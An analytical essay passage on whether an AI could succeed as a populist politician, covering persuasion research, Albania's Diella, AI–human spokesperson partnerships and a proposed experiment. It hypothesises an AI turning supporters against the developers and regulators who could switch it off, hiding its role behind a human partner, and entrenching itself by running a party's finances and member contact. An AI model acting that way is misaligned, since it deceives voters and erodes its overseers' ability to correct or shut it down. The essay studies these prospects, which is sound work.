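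Turning contact into loyalty is harder. The effects of one conversation mostly disappear within months, so an AI would have to keep talking to its followers, and many people pay little attention to politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that these limits will persist and that lasting, large-scale changes in opinion will remain difficult. An AI that people already used every day for work or companionship would have an advantage, since it wouldn't need to find an audience.

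To be a loyal follower in the populist sense, though, Joan would have to believe the AI even when the newspaper, the nurses' union and other chatbots all contradicted it. The persuasion experiments didn't test this. Weber's account of charisma doesn't rule it out, but doesn't show that it's likely.

### Who else could it blame?

Populists in office need followers to believe that somebody else still holds the real power. The more an AI has won support by claiming to know everything, the harder it would be for it to blame hidden enemies for its failures. Suppose an AI has run the county hospital for a year, waits for hip operations have hardly fallen, and it says that corrupt managers have been sabotaging the schedule. A human leader could plausibly claim that the managers hid this from them, but patients might wonder why a system that reads every record in the building didn't notice.

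An AI's developers and regulators would be its one believable enemy, at least at first, because they could switch it off or change it and voters couldn't remove them. Correa and Orbán relied on opponents of this kind, and many people already think AI serves the rich. But blaming developers and regulators would become less credible as the AI gained control of its own operation. Its supporters might overlook that control, since Correa's supporters went on blaming the press for years after he had taken over much of the state. Correa's supporters had voted for him, though, and few people in the German, British or Japanese surveys wanted an AI to replace politicians.

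Diella's speech is the closest an AI in office has come to attacking the elite. It included the claim that the real danger to constitutions had never been machines "but the inhumane decisions of people in power". Yet the speech took place during the speaking time of Rama, the most powerful person in the country. Right-wing opposition members walked out. Artan Fuga, an Albanian communications professor, told DW that Rama had used AI to create "a second center of attention", so that the opposition debated an avatar instead of the government's programme. This looks like a government using an AI to deflect criticism, which is easier than an AI persuading people that it is still an outsider.

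### A human face

Some AI politicians have relied on people to do what they couldn't. Matsuda stood in Tama on his robot's behalf, Rama gave Diella the floor, and the founders of the Synthetic Party offered to interpret Leader Lars. A human partner could supply citizenship, a local accent, a place on the ballot and perhaps time in prison. The AI could write the speeches, answer every supporter and work out which grievances were most common. By inference, such a partnership is the most plausible way for an AI to use the whole populist repertoire.

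If the partners were open about the arrangement, they could still say that the AI was incorruptible, but voters would ask who controlled it and what the human was getting out of it. If they kept it secret, they would avoid the public's dislike of AI rule. Robb Willer's team at Stanford found that political messages from AI and from humans were about equally persuasive to people who didn't know the source. But the partners couldn't boast that a hidden AI was a machine, and discovery would be disastrous for a politician who had claimed to be the people's own voice.

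The human spokesperson might also stop cooperating. Supporters would see, hear and vote for them, so any personal loyalty would probably go to them and not to the AI. Once in office, a popular spokesperson could ignore the AI, as many politicians have ignored the advisers who helped them win. An AI could reduce this risk by making itself hard to replace, for example by running the party's finances and its contact with members. This would give it considerable power without its having to persuade voters that an AI should rule.

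### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when an AI makes populist claims on its own behalf. El and Zou's models wrote for human candidates, and Hackenburg and colleagues' models argued about policies and a charity. Kollberg and colleagues compared populist arguments with plain ones, but only from invented human politicians.

A suitable experiment would combine these designs. Participants would hear from a human candidate, an AI that openly asks for authority, or a human who promises to carry out an AI's decisions. Each speaker would propose the same plan for a hospital, in either populist or plain language. Before the speech, researchers would measure participants' distrust, each component of their populist attitudes, and their opinions of AI. Afterwards, they would ask how sincere the speaker seemed, whether it was on the participant's side,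 and whether it should run the hospital. They could also let participants hand the speaker a real decision, such as how to divide a cash bonus among the group.

The main question would be whether the frame helps an AI as much as it helps a human. Suppose populist language raises support for the human from 40 to 44 per cent and support for the AI from 15 to 16. The frame would then have raised support for the AI by three points less than for the human. Differences like this are hard to detect. If the gap were as small as the 0.06 standard deviations that Kollberg and colleagues found for populist language, a standard calculation suggests that the experiment would need about 35,000 participants across the human and AI versions. That is less than half the number in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*.

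Some versions should include an opponent who points out which company owns the AI, since a real claimant would face one. The researchers should also contact participants again some months later to tell them that the hospital has missed its target. Half would hear the speaker admit a mistake, and the other half would hear the speaker blame saboteurs. If blaming saboteurs worked for the human but not for the AI, that would be the first direct evidence that an AI would struggle to remain a populist after winning.
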